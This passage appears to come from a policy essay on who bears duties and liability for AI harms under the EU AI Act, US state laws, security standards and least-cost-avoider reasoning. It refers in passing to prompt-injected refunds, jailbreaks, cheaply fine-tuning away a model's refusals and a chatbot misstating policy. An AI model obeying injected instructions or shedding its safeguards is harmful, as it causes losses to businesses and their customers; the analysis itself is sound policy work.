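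A deployer breaks the ban only if it uses a system for the purpose of making such material. It does not break the ban by using a poorly protected system for lawful work, even if the system produces a banned image by accident. The provider's duty, by contrast, concerns the quality of its safeguards.

For systems meant to make intimate images, the new law also addresses the consent problem that Narayanan and Kapoor came to recognise. According to its preamble, the safeguards for these systems should include a reliable way to collect and prove consent, which provides information the model lacks.

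A system provider has to consider only results that need no "significant technical modification". The law does not specify whether fine-tuning an open-weight model to stop it refusing requests counts as significant.

### When a deployer becomes a provider

A deployer can take on a provider's duties without training a model. The European Commission's *Article 25* applies those duties to a company that puts its name on an existing high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. If the kettle shop bought a general office assistant and used it to rank job applicants, the shop would become the provider of a high-risk system.

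The original system provider then loses its duties for that particular system, but it must help the new provider. The Omnibus specified that this help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. A provider that fails to help can now be fined. However, a provider can avoid the duty to help by stating clearly that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, and many will presumably add this to their terms.

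A separate paragraph requires the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a model for it to agree in writing on the information and technical access the system provider needs. Free and open-source components are exempt unless they are general-purpose models. As the text stands, the sentence that excuses a provider from helping does not excuse a model supplier from making this agreement.

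Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the Act does not say who must comply after someone modifies a general-purpose model, for example by fine-tuning it. Under the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a modifier becomes a model provider if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked* explains. The Commission assumes this if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original model. If the modifier cannot estimate the original model's training computing, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ for any other.

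A modifier that becomes a model's new provider normally has to document only the modification. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* says the modifier of a model with systemic risk must meet all the systemic-risk duties.

Almost no ordinary customer will reach the threshold, as the Commission intended. But the amount of computing used for a change is a poor measure of how much it affects safety. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token. Retraining a model of 100 billion weights on 300 million tokens, the number used to attack the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*, would take about 1.8 × 10²⁰ operations. The threshold for a model with systemic risk is more than 18,000 times higher. Someone could remove a model's refusal training and publish the result while staying far below it. The Commission could still argue that the change had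 significantly affected systemic risk, but the modifier would have no numerical threshold for judging this beforehand.

### American state laws

American states have tended to write separate laws for companies that develop the largest AI models and for businesses that use AI to make decisions about people. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to model developers. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but allows only 72 hours for reports.

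New York City's law on automated hiring tools puts the duty on the employer, even if another company built the tool and holds most of the information an auditor would want. An employer that uses such a tool to screen candidates needs an independent audit for bias from the past year and must tell candidates about the tool. Colorado passed a wider law in 2024, with duties for both developers and deployers of AI used in decisions such as hiring and lending, but legislators postponed it before it took effect.

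Neither group of laws does much about a refund triggered by prompt injection, because it is too small to be a catastrophe and is not a decision about someone's job or loan. The shop's duties in that case come mainly from older law and its own contracts.

### How standards assign the same tasks

Security standards cover more of the everyday cases. The UK government's voluntary code of practice on AI cyber security, published in January 2025, became the basis for ETSI EN 304 223, a European standard. Both documents assign each requirement to named roles, chiefly "developers", who create or adapt a model or system, and "system operators", who run it in their own organisation. A shop that builds its own assistant is likely to hold both roles, much as it does under the AI Act.

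RAND instead organizes its controls by the stages of a system's life, without saying which company should carry out each one. For example, it recommends paying people who report jailbreaks. A model provider can use such a report to retrain its model, but the kettle shop could do little except block the reported wording and forward the report. The shop could much more easily follow RAND's advice to give each application its own access token with the fewest privileges it needs.

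The US standards agency NIST is adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI through sets called overlays. In its 2025 concept paper, NIST proposed separate overlays for organisations that use an AI assistant, run one agent, run several agents, or develop models. The kettle shop could then pick the single-agent overlay without first working out its own legal role.

| Task | EU AI Act | UK code and ETSI standard | RAND |
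|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for injection | Model provider, where the risk is systemic; system provider, if the system is high-risk | Developer before release, operator before use | No company named |
| Setting permissions | No specific rule; part of the system provider's security duties if the system is high-risk | Developer and operator | Whoever connects the application |
| Reporting incidents | Model provider to the AI Office; deployer to the system provider first, if the system is high-risk | Developer and operator both need an incident plan | No company named; asks for clear ways to report harmful output |

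The UK code and the ETSI standard take the better approach to testing, because a provider's average results, like those for Opus 5, are weak evidence about one shop's assistant.

Microsoft's shared-responsibility table is more specific than the law about permissions. It divides AI services into the platform that runs the model, the application, and how people use it. A customer that builds its own application on a hosted model is responsible for the data and plug-ins it connects. If the customer buys a finished assistant such as Copilot, Microsoft is responsible for the application, but the customer still manages its employees' access and its own data. Under this division, Microsoft was responsible for fixing EchoLeak, a flaw in Copilot itself. However, Microsoft wrote the table for its own customers, and it does not determine who pays after a loss.

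Data protection law already sets out who must report a leak. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, the company that decides why and how to use personal data must normally notify the authority within 72 hours of learning of a breach. A supplier that processes the data on that company's behalf must tell the company without undue delay. If the kettle shop's assistant sends customers' addresses to a stranger, the shop must report the breach, even if the model was easy to manipulate.

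### Making the cheapest preventer pay

Duties like these set out in advance what companies must do. Liability determines who pays after harm occurs, and the prospect of paying gives companies a reason to prevent harm that no rule anticipated. One influential principle, associated with the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, assigns the loss to the party that could have prevented it most cheaply, known as the least-cost avoider.

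The cheapest measure in money is not always the best one, because it may not prevent much. If a measure costs *c* a year and prevents an expected loss of *h*, its value is

*h* − *c*,

and the principle favours the party whose measure has the highest value.

Suppose injected refunds cost each of 100,000 shops an average of £4,000 a year. A cap in the payment software costs a shop £300 a year and prevents £3,800 of the loss, a net saving of £3,500. Better training costs the model provider £10 million a year, or £100 per shop, and halves the loss, a net saving of £1,900 per shop. Making the shops pay for injected refunds would encourage them to use the cap, which saves more. These numbers are invented, but the cap's advantage is realistic.

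The principle gives different answers for different harms:

| Harm | Likely cheapest preventer | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak unlocks help with a weapon | Model provider | Someone has removed the safeguards from an open-weight model |
| An injected email triggers a refund | Kettle shop | The provider gave the shop false test results |
| A staff assistant reveals the payroll | Whoever built the search index | The owner had already shared the file with all staff |

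The person who jailbreaks the model could prevent the harm simply by not doing it, and he can be held legally responsible if he is found. The provider is the next best placed to prevent it, because a single repair protects everyone. FAR.AI found that defences against all the weaknesses it exploited were in use elsewhere, which suggests that some providers could make the repair fairly easily.

Who should pay for the payroll leak depends on who built what. If the shop's own programmer indexed the drive under an administrator's account, the shop should pay. If the seller promised that its product would respect file permissions and it didn't, the seller should pay, because it could have fixed the fault once for every customer. The shop is also the natural party to pay when its assistant misstates the shop's policy, as Air Canada's chatbot did with the airline's.

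### Objections

A party needs to know the risk to choose the right measure, and model providers know much more about their models than their customers do. A shop that has seen only a reassuring average may decide against a cap. McDermid and colleagues write that in established safety engineering, the analysis requires visibility of the design, and independent scrutiny increases with the potential for harm. A retailer renting a closed model can't see its design. This is a good reason to make providers disclose failure modes and pay when they conceal one, but a weaker reason to make them pay for every injected refund, since the shop can limit what its payment software does without knowing how the model works.

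Contracts can change how the law divides liability. A model provider's standard terms may limit what it owes and require the buyer to cover claims by others. Two large companies might negotiate a sensible division of the risk, but a small shop can only accept the terms or go elsewhere. The contract does not bind outsiders, such as a shop's customer whose address leaked. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and stops manufacturers from using contracts to escape liability to injured people. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not a shop's purely financial losses from bad refunds.

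Small deployers may also lack the skill to do what the principle expects of them. In IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, a practitioner who prepares companies for the high-risk rules describes a common belief that the deployer's duties are "the vendor's job". This is one adviser's experience, not a survey, but it is plausible for a company with no security staff.

In the earlier example, better training costs £10 million a year. It saves only another £10 million a year if all 100,000 shops set a refund cap, but £181 million if only one in ten does. A rule that makes shops pay for the losses may therefore be right in principle and still leave most of the loss in place, at least until shops learn from it. The company that sells shops their payment software could help by setting a cap by default. It may be able to prevent losses more cheaply than either the shops or the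 model provider, although debates about AI liability tend to overlook it.

Liability does not work when the wrongdoer has no money or cannot be found. A phisher abroad, for example, will not compensate his victims. Liability also helps little when a solvent defendant causes more harm than it can pay for. Suppose a company has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing £1 billion of harm. Preventing that harm is worth up to £1 million a year to society, but if the company is worth £2 million, the risk costs it only about £2,000 a year, because it cannot lose more than it has. Insurance helps only if insurers can estimate the risk and someone requires the company to buy it.

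Narayanan and Kapoor accept that nobody yet has a good way to allocate liability for misuse. They suggest that allocating it would be simple if safety were a property of the model, because developers would be liable only when their safeguards failed. *AI safety is not a model property* mentions the least-cost avoider in support of a narrower rule, which would require anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to monitor and report misuse. A host can do this more cheaply than the victims can, and the duty doesn't depend on catching a criminal who can pay. The rule would not cover someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine.

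For the largest harms, rules that apply beforehand are more useful than compensation. Article 55, SB 53 and the licence order that took Fable 5 offline are all meant to affect what a provider does before a disaster. They need officials who can judge whether a safeguard is good enough, and the dispute over Fable 5 showed how widely a government and a provider can disagree about that.
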